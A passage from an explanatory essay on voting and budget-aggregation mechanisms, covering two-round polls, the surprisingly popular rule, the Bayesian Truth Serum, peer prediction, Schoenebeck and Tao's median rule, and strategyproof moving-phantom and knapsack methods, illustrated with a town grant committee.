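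Deng and colleagues describe another mechanism whose threshold is never higher than this one and is sometimes lower. They prove that, under mild assumptions, no mechanism can reliably produce the majority wish in equilibrium below the new mechanism's threshold.

These results allow coalitions of any size, but in a large town a whole minority might find it hard to coordinate. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a coalition the majority can withstand. It uses an equilibrium concept developed in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which requires that no group of up to k people can gain by changing its strategy. The table applies the first paper's formula to signals that are right 60 percent of the time. An equilibrium that produces the majority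 wish exists if all possible coalitions are smaller than the size shown.

| Majority's share of voters | Coalition limit, as a share of all voters | As a share of the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 60% | 6% | 15% |
| 70% | 10% | 33% |
| 80% | 15% | 75% |
| Over 83.3% | No limit | No limit |

In the first row, majority members vote informatively and the minority splits evenly between the two options. The option that is correct for the majority gets about 55 percent of the vote, with about 30 points coming from the majority and 25 from the minority. A coalition of minority voters making up five percent of the electorate would have to switch to the other option to remove this lead.

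Even a very narrow majority can therefore get its way if its opponents are disorganised. But the calculation shows only that this pattern would be stable once it existed, not why a minority that keeps losing would divide its votes evenly. The limits also favour well-organised minorities, as quadratic voting does.

### Taking a poll before the vote

Good equilibria are of little use if voters can't find them. In the example with heavy publicity, residents would have to work out that they should follow a favourable signal about 70 percent of the time. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Art of Two-Round Voting* that many such votes have no equilibrium in which people with the same preferences all follow the same rule without randomising. They propose polling voters first and publishing the totals before a binding vote.

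People who want whichever option suits the facts can vote informatively in the poll, then vote sincerely in the second round, using the poll as evidence. Suppose 100 residents who want the better project take part in the poll and 62 report a favourable signal about the centre. Because of the heavy publicity, about 90 would receive favourable signals if the centre were better, and about 60 if the workshop were. The poll therefore strongly suggests that the workshop is better, even though the centre won it. If the projects were equally likely to be better beforehand, the centre would need more than about 77 percent in the poll to be more likely than the workshop to be the better project.

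Han and colleagues prove that this behaviour is an approximate strong equilibrium and that in large electorates every such equilibrium leads to the decision the majority wants. They also tested the idea by simulating voters with generative AI. When signals were biased, agents running on a reasoning model reached the informed majority decision more often in two rounds than in one.

Nobody sees the poll's total until everyone has taken part, so early participants can't influence later ones, as they could through the running totals in Salganik, Dodds and Watts's music experiment. The harder requirement is that voters know how common favourable signals would be in each case. Without that knowledge, residents might take 62 percent as a clear endorsement of the centre. Some rules have voters predict one another's answers to try to obtain this information.

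A poll also works less well when interests conflict. The proof covers voters who always prefer the same option, but not groups who would respond to the same facts in opposite ways. If landlords planned to use the poll to learn what the housing tax would do, tenants would have a reason to misreport their signals. Deng and colleagues similarly argue that the minority is unlikely to follow any plan for discovering the truth.

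### How people vote in the laboratory

Researchers can test these theories in experiments by giving people signals of known quality and paying them according to the result. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, did this with a task modelled on a jury trial. They varied the group size (three or six), the rule for conviction (majority or unanimity), and whether members could deliberate before voting.

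Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own signal pointed to innocence. This roughly matches the theory. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, it predicts that 31 percent of people with an innocent signal will vote this way in groups of three, and 65 percent in groups of six. The theory predicted group decisions less well. A unanimous verdict depends on every vote, so group outcomes can be far from equilibrium even when individual behaviour is close to it. One juror who always follows an innocent signal is enough to prevent many of the predicted wrongful convictions.

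In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2009) gave some voters better information than others and varied the size of the electorate, the share of partisans and the initial probability that each option was correct. Participants behaved as if they knew about the curse and adjusted their votes to compensate, though incompletely and to different degrees. Turnout, margins of victory and the quality of decisions still closely followed the theory. An earlier version of the paper found clear evidence against the idea that people simply vote for whichever option their own information favours.

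Other evidence is mixed. McMurray cites research on real elections in which people support their second choice when their first seems unlikely to win. These voters are thinking about whether their ballots will matter, but that doesn't show that they treat a hypothetical tie as evidence about the facts. McMurray also cites an experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which participants failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting.

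Voters may not need to reason about ties to behave as the theory predicts. McMurray suggests that people could ask which voters should take part for the good of the group, then apply the answer to themselves. A resident who knows little about either project might well then leave the choice to others. It is much harder to see how Ben would reach his vote for the workshop this way, because he would need to know how strongly publicity had affected the other members' signals and whether anyone else was already correcting for it. Experimenters tell participants how reliable their signals are, but a grant committee rarely has that information.

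## Rules that ask voters to predict each other

A group can correct for publicity only if somebody knows how strongly it affects opinion. Several rules try to get this information by asking voters to predict one another's answers. These rules are meant to recover a truth that the majority misses, even when no one can check the answer.

### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Its "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted on average.

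Suppose again that 90 percent of residents get a favourable signal about the advice centre if it is the better project, and 60 percent do if the workshop is better. (Prelec and colleagues use the same percentages in their example.) If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, a resident with a favourable signal thinks the centre has a 60 percent chance of being better, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent of residents will name the centre. A resident with an unfavourable signal puts the chance at 20 percent and predicts 66 percent.

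| Better project | Residents who name the centre | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice centre | 90% | 77% | Advice centre |
| Repair workshop | 60% | 73% | Repair workshop |

The centre wins a majority in both cases, but the surprisingly popular rule picks the better project each time. Residents don't know which case they are in, so every prediction is a weighted average of 60 and 90 and falls between them. In a large town, the actual share will be close to 60 or 90, so the correct answer gets more support than people predicted.

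Residents need to know both percentages, even though the organisers don't. Suppose residents underestimated the effect of publicity and believed the percentages were 80 and 30. If the workshop were better, they would predict on average that 56 percent would name the centre. Because 60 percent actually would, the centre would be surprisingly popular and the rule would wrongly choose it. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the available evidence, so it can't correct for an exaggerated report that everyone believes.

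The rule can favour an informed minority because people with unusual knowledge often know that it is unusual. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of asking whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Suppose 30 percent of people correctly say west and predict that 15 percent will agree with them. The other 70 percent say east and predict that only 10 percent will say west. West wins because its actual share of the answers, 30 percent, is higher than the average prediction of 11.5 percent.

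Asking people how confident they are would not give the same information. Prelec and colleagues show this with two model questions in which each person combines a shared starting belief with one private signal.

| | Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania | Columbia is the capital of South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
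| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes answers predicted by those who answer yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes answers predicted by those who answer no | 71% | 25% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, so no rule that uses only these can get both right. The predictions distinguish them, because "yes" gets fewer votes than everyone predicts on the first question and more on the second.

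### Tests on facts and on future events

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but 14 percent for general knowledge. People predicted a fairly even split on most general knowledge questions, and the rule rarely differs from majority voting when they do.

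The art study is the closest to judging grants. Professionals judged whether each work was worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10 percent of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works were rare, and the vote counted this shared assumption once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50 percent to about 25 percent. A panel that expects most proposals to be mediocre might overlook an exceptional one for the same reason.

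Later tests on future events were less encouraging. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) applied the rule to 256 American football games, using the predictions of people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. The rule predicted 170 games correctly, a figure Lee and colleagues corrected from 174 after finding a coding error. This was slightly below the result they reported for the majority of the same people. In one game, 22 percent of participants picked the Cleveland Browns, while the average prediction was that 20 percent would. Because of this difference of two percentage points, the rule chose the Browns against a 78 percent majority, and the Browns lost.

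Rutchick and colleagues ran three further tests and gave participants a quiz on the subject. The table shows how often each method predicted the winner.

| Events | Participants | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 54% | 51% |
| 216 football games | Students with high quiz scores | 59% | 60% |
| 110 election races | All online workers | 79% | 80% |
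| 110 election races | Self-described experts | 77% | 72% |
| 110 election races | Workers with high quiz scores | 80% | 83% |
| 465 basketball games | Mainly fans and sports bettors | 66% | 67% |

The rule did slightly better than the majority among people who had shown that they knew the subject, and worse among people who only said they did. These differences are too small to support firm conclusions, since the largest gain among high scorers was three or four election races. FiveThirtyEight, a statistical forecasting site, beat the rule in all three tests. The rule may do better on state capitals than on forecasts because some people know a capital for certain, while nobody knows who will win next week's game. Judging a project's past results is more like naming a capital if some voters have seen the project's accounts, and choosing next year's grants is more like predicting a game.

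### Paying for honest answers

These tests gave participants little reason to lie, but voters who care about the outcome can misreport their predictions to change it. Suppose the workshop is better, so 60 percent of residents name the centre and the average prediction is 73 percent. If a random fifth of residents changed their predictions for the centre to zero, the average would fall to 59 percent and the centre would win.

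Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment scheme that Prelec published in 2004. It pays people for accurate predictions, and also pays them for their answers according to

ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore earns money if it is surprisingly popular and loses money if it is surprisingly unpopular. The table shows the payments for answers in the example with heavy publicity, at $10 per point. The town could add a fixed fee so that nobody ended up owing money.

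| Answer | If the centre is better | If the workshop is better |
|---|---|---|
| Advice centre | $1.60 | −$1.96 |
| Repair workshop | −$8.32 | $4.24 |

A resident whose signal favours the workshop thinks the workshop has an 80 percent chance of being better. If everyone else is honest, that resident expects to gain $1.73 by naming the workshop and to lose $1.24 by naming the centre. A resident whose signal favours the centre expects to gain 18 cents by naming the centre and to lose $3.30 by naming the workshop. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. More generally, each person expects their own signal to be more common than others predict, so they expect their honest answer to be surprisingly popular. The argument assumes a large group whose members held the same beliefs before they received their signals.

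Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a related method, peer prediction, in 2005. Voters report only their signals, and the organisers use each report to predict another voter's. To do this, they need to know how common each signal is in each case. If Ana reports a favourable signal, they calculate a 78 percent chance that Ben will report one too, and if she reports an unfavourable signal, they calculate 66 percent. They pay Ana according to how well the forecast based on her report matches Ben's report.

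One suitable payment is $10 × (1 − e²), where e is the difference between the forecast and Ben's report, which counts as 1 if favourable and 0 if not. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest forecast earns the most on average. If Ben is honest and Ana's signal is favourable, she expects $8.28 for reporting it and $8.14 for lying. The difference is only 14 cents, so the town would have to pay far more if she had a substantial private stake in the decision.

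Peer prediction also has equilibria that reveal nothing. If Ana and Ben both always give favourable reports, each earns $9.52. Ana would earn $8.84 by switching to an unfavourable report, and each would earn an average of $8.15 if both were honest, so they have a good reason to coordinate on the uninformative answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum has a similar problem. If everyone else answers by tossing a coin and predicts an even split, each answer earns zero on average, so an honest answer earns no more than a random one. According to *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, every known peer prediction mechanism has equilibria in which people don't tell the truth.

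### Paying people to agree with the majority

A simpler scheme would reward people who vote with the majority, or fine those who don't. Some blockchain projects have proposed this to encourage informed voting, but in the example with heavy publicity it would discourage it. If others vote as their signals indicate, the centre wins whichever project is better, so a resident with evidence for the workshop earns the reward by voting for the centre anyway, whereas the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay that resident to report the evidence.

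Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Andrew Hall analyse such rewards in a16z crypto's *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*, published by a venture capital firm's cryptocurrency arm. If running totals are visible, late voters can simply copy the leader. Even if the totals are hidden, voters can guess. Suppose option A has a probability q of being right, with q above one half, and everyone else in the rewarded group learns the truth and votes for the right option. Someone who also pays k to learn the truth is certain to get the reward R, while someone who guesses A gets it with probability q. Learning is worthwhile only if

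R − k ≥ qR, or R ≥ k/(1 − q).

If the cost is $11, the reward must be at least $27.50 when q is 0.6 and $220 when q is 0.95. In the paper's example, a project with five members wants three to vote, two of them informed. The voters' time and research cost them $23 in total, but the project must pay out $71.50, partly because it doesn't know each member's costs. There is always an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything, because a member who expects the others to guess gains nothing by knowing the truth.

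*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Modibo Camara, Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier) proposes paying committee members to predict the vote. Members predict the result and then vote, and the majority usually decides. There is a small chance that one randomly chosen member decides alone, so every vote could matter. Members earn money for accurate predictions but not for voting a particular way. If Ana's own interests are related to how others will vote, learning about those interests helps her predict the result. Once she knows what she wants, she has no reason to vote against it.

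In the best equilibria, a large committee almost always makes the choice that is best for the population. Even in the worst equilibria, it does at least as well as someone choosing with only the information everyone had at the start. The simple version of this scheme assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, that they can learn exactly what they want at some cost, and that the organisers can spend as much as they like. Nobody had tested it when the paper appeared.

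### A voting rule without payments

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, designed a rule that gives voters a reason to be honest without paying them. It aims at the majority wish, the option that most voters would prefer if they knew the facts. Some voters support one option regardless of the facts, some oppose it regardless, and the rest, whom Schoenebeck and Tao call contingent voters, want whichever option the facts favour. For a choice between the advice centre and the workshop, the rule works as follows:

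1. Each voter chooses one of four statements: "I want the centre, whatever others think", "I want the workshop, whatever others think", "What I have learned makes me more inclined towards the centre" or "What I have learned makes me more inclined towards the workshop".
2. Voters who chose either of the last two statements predict what percentage of all voters will choose a statement in favour of the centre.
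3. The organisers enter a prediction of 0 for each fixed supporter of the centre and 100 for each fixed opponent, then find the median of all the predictions.
4. If more than half of the voters are fixed supporters or more than half are fixed opponents, that group gets its way. Otherwise, the centre wins if the percentage of statements in its favour is above the median prediction, and the workshop wins if it isn't.

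On the questionnaire, contingent voters report how their views have changed, not which project they now prefer. A voter whose confidence in the centre has risen from 10 to 30 percent would still choose the workshop, even though their evidence favours the centre.

Suppose 30 percent of a large town are fixed supporters of the centre, 30 percent are fixed opponents and 40 percent are contingent. Contingent voters get signals with the same publicity bias as before. Those with a favourable signal expect 78 percent of contingent voters to share it, so they predict total support of 30 + 0.4 × 78, or about 61 percent. Those with an unfavourable signal predict about 56 percent.

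| Better project | Statements in favour of the centre | Median prediction | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice centre | 66% | 61% | Advice centre |
| Repair workshop | 54% | 61% | Repair workshop |

The rule also works in fairly small groups. With 30 fixed supporters, 30 fixed opponents and 41 contingent voters, it would choose what the majority wants about 99 percent of the time. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that the chance of failure falls exponentially as the electorate grows.

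### Why the rule uses a median

Each voter's prediction acts as a threshold, and the voter wants the centre to win if its support is above that level. Fixed supporters always want it to win, so their threshold is 0, and fixed opponents never do, so theirs is 100. The centre wins if its support exceeds more than half of the thresholds, just as Galton's committee would raise a grant if more than half of its members wanted a larger one.

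When neither fixed group is a majority, the median is always a contingent voter's prediction. Using the mean instead would give the fixed groups too much influence. For example, if the workshop were better, the mean prediction would be 53.7 percent, and the centre would wrongly win with 54 percent.

The median also removes the fixed groups' incentive to lie. Supporters of the centre want as many statements in its favour and as low a threshold as possible. The rule already counts their statements for the centre and sets their predictions to 0, so they can't do better by pretending to be contingent. Honesty is their best strategy whatever others do, and the same is true of fixed opponents.

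Coalitions don't help either. If everyone is honest, contingent voters almost always get the outcome they want, so they have no reason to join one. Fixed supporters and fixed opponents want opposite results, so they can't both gain from a deal. Even a deal that lets the centre win more often when it is worse and less often when it is better can't benefit both groups, because the model assumes that supporters value a win more, and opponents mind it less, when the centre is better. Each fixed group would have to act alone, and neither is large enough to move the median outside the range of the contingent voters' predictions. Honest voting is therefore an approximate strong equilibrium. Plain majority voting can also reach the majority wish in equilibrium when preferences are aligned, as Han, Tao and colleagues note, but voters may have to calculate when to vote against their own signals.

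The guarantee depends on voters knowing the size of each group. Suppose everyone believes the split is 30, 30 and 40 percent, but 40 percent are fixed supporters of the centre and only 20 percent are fixed opponents. If the workshop is better, the centre gets 64 percent of the statements, more than any contingent voter predicted, and wins.

Schoenebeck and Tao prove that no rule that treats all voters alike can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose one in six contingent voters sees favourable evidence if a project is good, and none do if it is bad. If a third of the town are fixed supporters, half of them can pose as contingent voters who saw favourable evidence, and the other half as contingent voters who saw none. About a sixth of the town then reports favourable evidence about a bad project. A town with no fixed supporters would give almost the same answers about a good project. If the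 organisers and voters don't know which kind of town they are in, no such rule can reliably make the right choice in both while also preventing coalitions from gaining by lying.

Schoenebeck and Tao use the example of a university department, where members know how many colleagues specialise in each field and can guess whom those colleagues will support. Residents of a large town may know much less about how many of their neighbours have already made up their minds. The model also assumes that good news about an option makes it more attractive to everyone. This excludes cases like the housing tax, where landlords and tenants react to the same facts in opposite ways. Deng and colleagues study such cases separately.

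### More than two projects

Schoenebeck and Tao's rule handles only two options. With more, there is no single line from 0 to 100 on which to find a median. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also shows that if any of three or more options can win and no voter is a dictator, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. A town could apply the rule to each project separately to decide whether to fund it. For 20 projects, voters would have to make up to 20 predictions and know the mix of fixed supporters and opponents for each. The town might also approve more projects than it could afford.

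The surprisingly popular rule can extend to rankings, but asking for full predictions soon becomes impractical because three projects have six possible rankings and 20 have more than two quintillion. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), Hosseini and co-authors asked for simpler predictions, such as which ranking voters expect to be most common. According to *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024), their method recovered true rankings substantially better than standard voting rules. That comparison involved only a few options at a time. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) develops versions for longer lists, in which each voter ranks and predicts only part of the list.

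Most trials of these methods have used questions with known answers or events whose outcomes were soon known. Prelec's group at MIT has applied the Bayesian Truth Serum to art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting, according to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Prelec and colleagues recommend the surprisingly popular rule for panels that judge scientific or artistic merit, because it needs neither a track record for each judge nor a later event to settle the question. But members of a grant panel may have favourites, whereas participants in the 2017 experiments had no stake in which answer won. Schoenebeck and Tao's rule addresses that problem, but they had not tried it with real voters when they published it. They suggested first testing it on groups choosing between two films, then asking people how much they enjoyed the one they watched.

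## Dividing a budget: means, medians and honest reports

If the town wants to pay projects in proportion to last year's savings, the committee's budget ballots are imperfect estimates of a correct split. The table lists the five proposals for each project from lowest to highest, in thousands of dollars.

| Project | Proposals | Mean | Median | Correct grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice centre | 10, 20, 30, 30, 40 | 26 | 30 | 45 |
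| Repair workshop | 0, 10, 50, 50, 60 | 34 | 50 | 25 |
| Insulation scheme | 10, 20, 30, 50, 90 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Neither the mean nor the median could give the advice centre its $45,000, because nobody proposed more than $40,000.

### The best estimate depends on the errors

Suppose each proposal x for a project equals the correct grant θ plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal curve, the probability of a proposal is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2σ²), where σ is the typical size of an error. The product of these probabilities across voters is largest when θ minimizes the sum of squared distances from the proposals, so the most likely value of θ is their mean.

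If large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, the median can be better than the mean. Under a Laplace distribution, the probability of a proposal is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|/b), where b again measures the size of the errors. The median is then the most likely θ, because it minimises the sum of its distances to the proposals. In a large group, the median's typical error is about 25 percent larger than the mean's under normal errors and about 29 percent smaller under Laplace errors.

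Galton preferred the median because one extreme ballot can move the mean of a small group a long way. But every proposal must be between zero and the whole budget, so one of n voters can move the mean by at most 1/n of the budget. The median has no such limit, because if half of a large town gives a project everything and the other half gives it nothing, one more voter can move the median from zero to the whole budget.

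*A knapsack for collective decision-making* (2024) compares ways of combining estimates of projects' values in a model where expertise varies. It finds that when expertise is narrowly spread, so that everyone judges many projects poorly, the mean does best, followed by the median, delegation and relying on an individual, in that order. The mean uses every estimate, whereas an accurate estimate determines the median only if it is the middle one.

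### Two failures of the median

Suppose three members submit the ballots (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each giving the whole budget to a different project. The median for every project is zero, so no rescaling of the medians can fill the budget. The mean gives each project a third of the budget.

This can easily happen with a long list. If each resident divides the money between four of 20 projects, the average project gets money on only a fifth of the ballots. To have a median above zero, a project must get money on more than half of the ballots.

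The median can also miss a valuable project that few people know. Suppose a project deserves half the budget, but only 40 percent of voters have heard of it. If those voters all enter 50 percent and everyone else enters zero, the median is zero and the mean is 20 percent. If the share of voters who know the project rose from 49 to 51 percent, the median would jump from zero to the correct 50 percent.

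Taking the median of only the positive entries would give the right answer here, and Briman and colleagues report that one of Optimism's funding rounds did this. But it discards the judgment of anyone who studied a project and decided it deserved nothing. If 997 residents gave a useless project zero and three supporters each gave it half the budget, the median of the positive entries would be half the budget. A "don't know" box would separate ignorance from a low opinion if voters used it honestly.

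### Why the mean rewards exaggeration

Suppose two voters divide a budget between two projects by averaging their reports. One wants (0.75, 0.25) and the other wants (0, 1). If both are honest, the mean is (0.375, 0.625). If the first voter reports (1, 0) instead, the mean becomes (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to what that voter wants. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where exaggerating gets a voter exactly their ideal split. If the ideal splits are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), the second voter can get an even split by reporting (0, 1).

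In a large town each voter can move the mean only slightly, but loses nothing by exaggerating. Suppose five members want to give the workshop 90, 80, 70, 20 and 10 percent of a budget that it shares with one other project. If all five report honestly, the mean is 54 percent. If they all exaggerate, three report 100 and two report zero, so the workshop gets 60 percent. Nobody can then gain by changing their ballot, because the three who want more have already reported the maximum and the two who want less have already reported zero. The ballots no longer show the members' original estimates, only whether each was above or below 60 percent.

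### Strategyproof medians for two projects

The ordinary median avoids this problem when there are two projects and voters have single-peaked preferences. If a voter honestly reports the share they want and the median is lower, raising their report changes nothing, because it is already above the median. They could move the median only by reporting a figure below it, which would push the result further from what they want.

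The economist Hervé Moulin found all the rules with this property in 1980. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* explains that, for two projects, a continuous rule that treats voters alike is strategyproof if and only if it takes the median of the n voters' ballots and n + 1 fixed imaginary ballots, called phantoms. The phantoms don't change with the real ballots, so the argument for the ordinary median still applies.

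The positions of the phantoms determine the rule. For five voters, placing three phantoms at zero and three at 100 gives the ordinary median, which is 70 percent in the workshop example. Placing all six at 50 gives an even split whatever the voters want. Spacing them evenly, at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, gives 60 percent, so members who report honestly get the same result as when everyone exaggerated under the mean.

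Even spacing is also the only placement that divides money proportionally when each voter wants to give everything to one project. If three of five voters want only the workshop, it gets 60 percent. No other placement guarantees a result as close to the mean.

### Moving phantoms

With three projects, taking a separate median for each can exceed the budget, as the committee's total of $110,000 shows. Rescaling the medians to $27,300, $45,500 and $27,300 fixes the total but gives Carla a reason to lie. Her ideal split, in thousands, is (20, 50, 30), and the rescaled result differs from it by a total of 14.5 across the three projects. If she reported (16, 50, 34), the medians would be 30, 50 and 34, and the rescaled result would differ from her ideal by only 12.6.

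Rupert Freeman, David Pennock, Dominik Peters and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan solved this problem in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* by letting the phantoms move. Their "independent markets" rule works like this for five voters:

1. Start with six phantoms at zero for every project.
2. Raise them together while keeping them evenly spaced, at 0, t, 2t, 3t, 4t and 5t.
3. For each project, take the median of the five real proposals and the six phantoms.
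4. Stop when the medians add up to the budget.

The table shows the calculation for the committee, in thousands of dollars.

| Gap between phantoms (t) | Advice centre | Repair workshop | Insulation scheme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 55 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 13.3 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 120 |

At a gap of 13.3, the 11 figures for the workshop are 0, 0, 10, 13.3, 26.7, 40, 50, 50, 53.3, 60 and 66.7, so the median is 40. As the gap widens, the total of the medians rises continuously from zero to more than the budget, so some gap always makes the total equal to the budget.

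Moving the phantoms in response to the ballots doesn't give voters a new way to cheat. The proof divides the effect of a lie into two stages. In the first, the phantoms stay still, and the lie can only move grants away from the liar's ideal. In the second, the phantoms move to restore the total, which may bring some grants closer to that ideal, but by no more than the lie moved grants away.

Carla's earlier lie shows both stages. Honest reporting gives (30, 40, 30), which is 20 away from her ideal. If she reports (16, 50, 34), the insulation grant first rises by four, to more than she wants. The phantoms then fall to bring the total back to 100, which takes four from the workshop, although she wanted it to have more. The final allocation is (30, 36, 34), which is 28 away from her ideal.

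The rule can also be read as a game. Each member gets one credit per project and can spend any part of it on that project, and the money is split in proportion to the credits spent. Members spend a full credit on each project they consider underfunded and nothing on those they consider overfunded. The game's only equilibrium division is the one the independent markets rule selects. In the example, the committee spends 7.5 credits in total. Ana, Ben and Carla together spend three on the workshop, which gets 40 percent of the money, and each of the other projects gets 2.25 credits and 30 percent of the money.

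### Majority or proportional division

The phantoms can move in other ways without losing strategyproofness. For example, they can rise one at a time, each going from zero to the whole budget before the next one starts. The rule then chooses a split with the smallest possible total distance from the voters' ballots. If several splits tie, it chooses the most equal one. For the committee, it again chooses (30, 40, 30).

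The two rules differ sharply when voters are polarised. Suppose 100 voters want to give everything to one project and 99 want to give everything to another. Each dollar moved from the first project to the second brings 99 voters closer to their ideal and takes 100 further away, so the distance-minimising rule gives the first project the whole budget. The independent markets rule gives it 100/199, or 50.3 percent. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* gives the example of families who each vote to fund only their neighbourhood school. Minimising distance would give all the money to the most populous district.

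Which division is better depends on what the ballots mean. If the families want different things, a proportional split gives each group its share. But suppose all 199 voters are trying to identify the one project that deserves the whole budget, and each is independently right with probability 0.6. If they split 110 to 89, the odds in favour of the larger side's project are about 5,000 to one, yet a proportional split would give almost 45 percent of the money to the other project. If they split 100 to 99, the odds are only three to two, so giving everything to the more likely project would be a gamble.

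A proportional rule can choose a budget that every voter likes less than some alternative, even when the voters agree on most of the spending. If one voter wants (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another wants (0.8, 0, 0.2), the independent markets rule chooses (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but both voters would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With enough projects, the distance-minimising rule is the only moving-phantom rule that never leaves room for an improvement of this kind, and it isn't proportional. Brandt and co-authors proved a stronger result, that no strategyproof rule, moving-phantom or not, can be proportional and also rule out all such improvements (cited in Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, 2026).

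Cembrano and colleagues propose a compromise called UtilProp, which raises the phantoms one at a time but stops them at evenly spaced heights. With five voters, these heights are 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and zero percent of the budget. UtilProp gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in the two-voter example and (30, 40, 30) for the committee. It also divides money proportionally between polarised groups.

To measure the loss from requiring proportionality, Cembrano and colleagues add up, across voters, the share of the budget that goes where each voter wanted it. Suppose ten of 100 voters want to give everything to one project, and the other 90 each want to give everything to a different project of their own. A proportional split gives the shared project 10 percent and the others 1 percent each, for a total of 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. Giving everything to the shared project would bring the total to 10, about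 5.3 times as much. With 100 voters, every proportional rule falls short by at least this factor in the worst case, and UtilProp never falls short by more. On every set of ballots, UtilProp also does at least as well by this measure as any other proportional moving-phantom rule.

This notion of proportionality restricts the result only when each voter wants to fund just one project. Cembrano and colleagues also consider a stronger requirement, under which each voter controls an equal share of the budget and never pays towards a project that gets more than they wanted. No rule that treats projects alike can meet this requirement and be strategyproof. If two voters report (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), such a rule must divide the budget equally among the three projects, which spends two-thirds of it as the first voter wished. If the first voter instead reports (5/12, 7/24, 7/24), they can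 get exactly that split, which raises the fraction to 17/24.

### Strategyproof rules outside the family

*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* left open whether any reasonable strategyproof rule exists outside the moving-phantom family. No such rule exists for two projects, but for three or more, de Berg and colleagues found some that are continuous and treat all voters equally and all projects equally.

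Their construction starts from GreedyMax, a moving-phantom rule that raises all the grants together but stops each one at the highest amount any voter proposed for that project. If a project gets more than a set limit, such as half the budget, the organisers cut its grant to the limit and divide the excess equally between the other projects. The resulting rule is strategyproof but not very useful for finding merit. It gives each of the committee's projects a third of the money, because only the highest proposals count and all three exceed $33,333. With a limit of one half, even a unanimous vote for (0.9, 0.1, 0) would produce (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

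According to Cembrano and colleagues, none of the known strategyproof rules outside the family is proportional. De Berg and colleagues also prove that rules outside the family cannot guarantee a result closer to the mean. For any strategyproof rule that is continuous and treats all voters alike and all projects alike, some set of ballots makes one project's grant differ from the mean by at least (m − 1)/2m of the budget, where m is the number of projects. This is a third of the budget with three projects and almost half with 20. Where the mean of honest ballots would be the best estimate, a community may therefore have to accept a large error to remove the incentive to lie.

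### Knapsack voting

*Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2020) describes a more familiar way to count budget ballots. Each voter allocates the whole budget, and every dollar of every project counts as a separate candidate. A voter who allocates $4 to a project is voting for its first four dollars. The dollars with the most votes are funded until the budget runs out.

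Suppose three voters divide $10 among three projects as (4, 5, 1), (3, 5, 2) and (0, 0, 10). At least two voters support each of the first three dollars for the first project, the first five for the second and the first two for the third. These dollars add up to the whole budget, so the result is (3, 5, 2). This resembles Galton's series of votes on whether a grant should exceed one sum and then a higher one, except that the budget determines how many votes a dollar needs.

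Knapsack voting and the distance-minimising rule differ only in how they break ties. In the committee's vote, 50,000 of the dollars have at least four votes each and another 60,000 have exactly three. Only 50,000 of those 60,000 fit in the budget, so the tie-breaking order decides whether the workshop gets $40,000 or $50,000.

Goel and colleagues show that this rule is also a maximum likelihood estimator. In their model there is a true set of dollars that deserve funding, and each voter independently submits a ballot with probability proportional to

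exp(number of dollars on which the ballot agrees with the true set).

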